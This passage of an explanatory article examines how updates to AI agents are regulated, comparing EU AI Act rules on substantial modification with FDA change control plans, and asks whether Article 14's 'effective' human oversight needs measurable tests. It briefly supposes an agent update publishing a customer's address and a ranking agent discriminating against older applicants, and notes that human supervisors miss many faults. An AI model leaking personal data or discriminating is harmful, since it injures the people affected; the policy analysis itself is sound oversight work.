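The advice that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. It would seem to rule out ranking job applicants, which the Act allows under conditions. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

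Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also has guidance for government bodies. Its *Agentic AI addendum*, which extends the government's technical standard for AI, calls for kill switches and rollback to restore "the last known safe state", which Knight Capital's rollback failed to do.

### How the FDA approves updates in advance

Like agent developers, medical device makers wanted to improve their software often, but a significant change could require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a **predetermined change control plan** along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

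Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and release procedure for each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays of adults. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The company can release a retrained version to hospitals if it finds 96% and meets the limit on false alarms, but not if it finds 93%.

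Using the software on children would fall outside the plan, so the ordinary rules would apply. They require a new application for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes outside the plan, the company may only need to document its reasoning. Loosening the pass mark would also normally need the FDA's review, so the company can't do it on its own after a bad result.

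Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. The bug-report team could write its own plan for changes. It might approve in advance any new release of the bug-report library that passes review, replay and a sandbox trial with the same permissions. A new tool or wider network access would always need a new decision.

Advance approval works less well for an agent than for an X-ray program, which has one task that the company can score against images with known answers. An agent with a shell can take far more actions than any plan could list, and replay tends to miss rare failures. Advance approval is therefore safest for changes that leave the agent's powers unchanged.

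### The bug-report agent

The company that built the bug-report agent is both its provider and its deployer. Fixing code for internal use is not on the Annex III list, so the duties in the table above do not apply. The company must still take steps to help its staff understand AI, and data protection law covers the customer details in the reports. If version 2 published a customer's address, the company would generally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. NIST's controls and the agencies' advice are voluntary.

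A later update could make the agent high-risk even if its model and tools stay the same. For example, version 3 might also assign bugs to programmers according to their past behaviour, or score their work. Annex III lists both uses under employment. The reviewer should therefore compare the purposes of the two versions as well as their permissions.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and an employer has used it since 2026. Selecting job applicants is on the Annex III list. The Act exempts some minor uses on that list, but this agent doesn't qualify because it profiles people. The employer can still use the same version after December 2, 2027, without the new duties applying, as long as the design does not change significantly.

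In March 2028 the software company replaces the model. If the new model ranks applicants differently, this is probably a significant change, and the company must meet all the high-risk requirements. For an employment system, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. If the new version also rejects the lowest-ranked applicants automatically, the change is more clearly significant, because the agent now makes decisions that a recruiter used to make.

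Before release, the company can test the new version on old applications, subject to data protection law. To try it on current applicants, the company needs an approved plan under Article 60 and each applicant's informed consent. Applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the company should compare the versions by randomly assigning only applicants who agreed. It should also keep a recruiter in charge of every decision, since a rejected applicant may have taken another job by the time anyone finds a mistake. Or the company can complete the conformity assessment and then release the new version gradually under the ordinary rules.

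The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent supervisors, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants about the system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the agent. The same applies if it makes a substantial modification, for example by switching the model.

If the new version discriminated against older applicants, this could be a serious incident. The company could go back to the old version at once, but it should preserve the faulty one and its logs. Under the Act, a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause.

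### Is "effective" oversight too vague?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system but contains no test of effectiveness. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. That objection is too strong, since supervisors in experiments did catch some faults. But they missed so many that a company could appoint a trained person, install a stop button and still prevent little harm. Research by the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, reported on the website SAIG, found that Article 14's flexibility makes it hard to apply and that deployers need concrete criteria.

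The best reason for flexibility is that systems differ. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to react is fast enough for a list of applicants that a recruiter will read tomorrow, but too slow for a command that deletes a database. A single limit on reaction time would be too loose for the database command or needlessly strict for the applicant list. Another reason is that good tests may not exist yet. The six agencies say that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

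These are good arguments against setting one number for every system, but each provider could still be required to measure its own. NIST's catalogue already works this way in part. Many of its controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often someone must review the logs, and an auditor can then check them. A provider could likewise be required to state which errors a supervisor should catch, how quickly, and how often supervisors did so in a trial. For the ranking agent, the trial might insert some plainly wrong rankings into a recruiter's work and count how many the recruiter corrects.

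The Commission could ask for such figures without changing the law, because the Act already requires it to issue guidelines on applying Article 14. Providers would have an incentive to plant easy errors, so the authorities would need to see the test cases as well as the scores.
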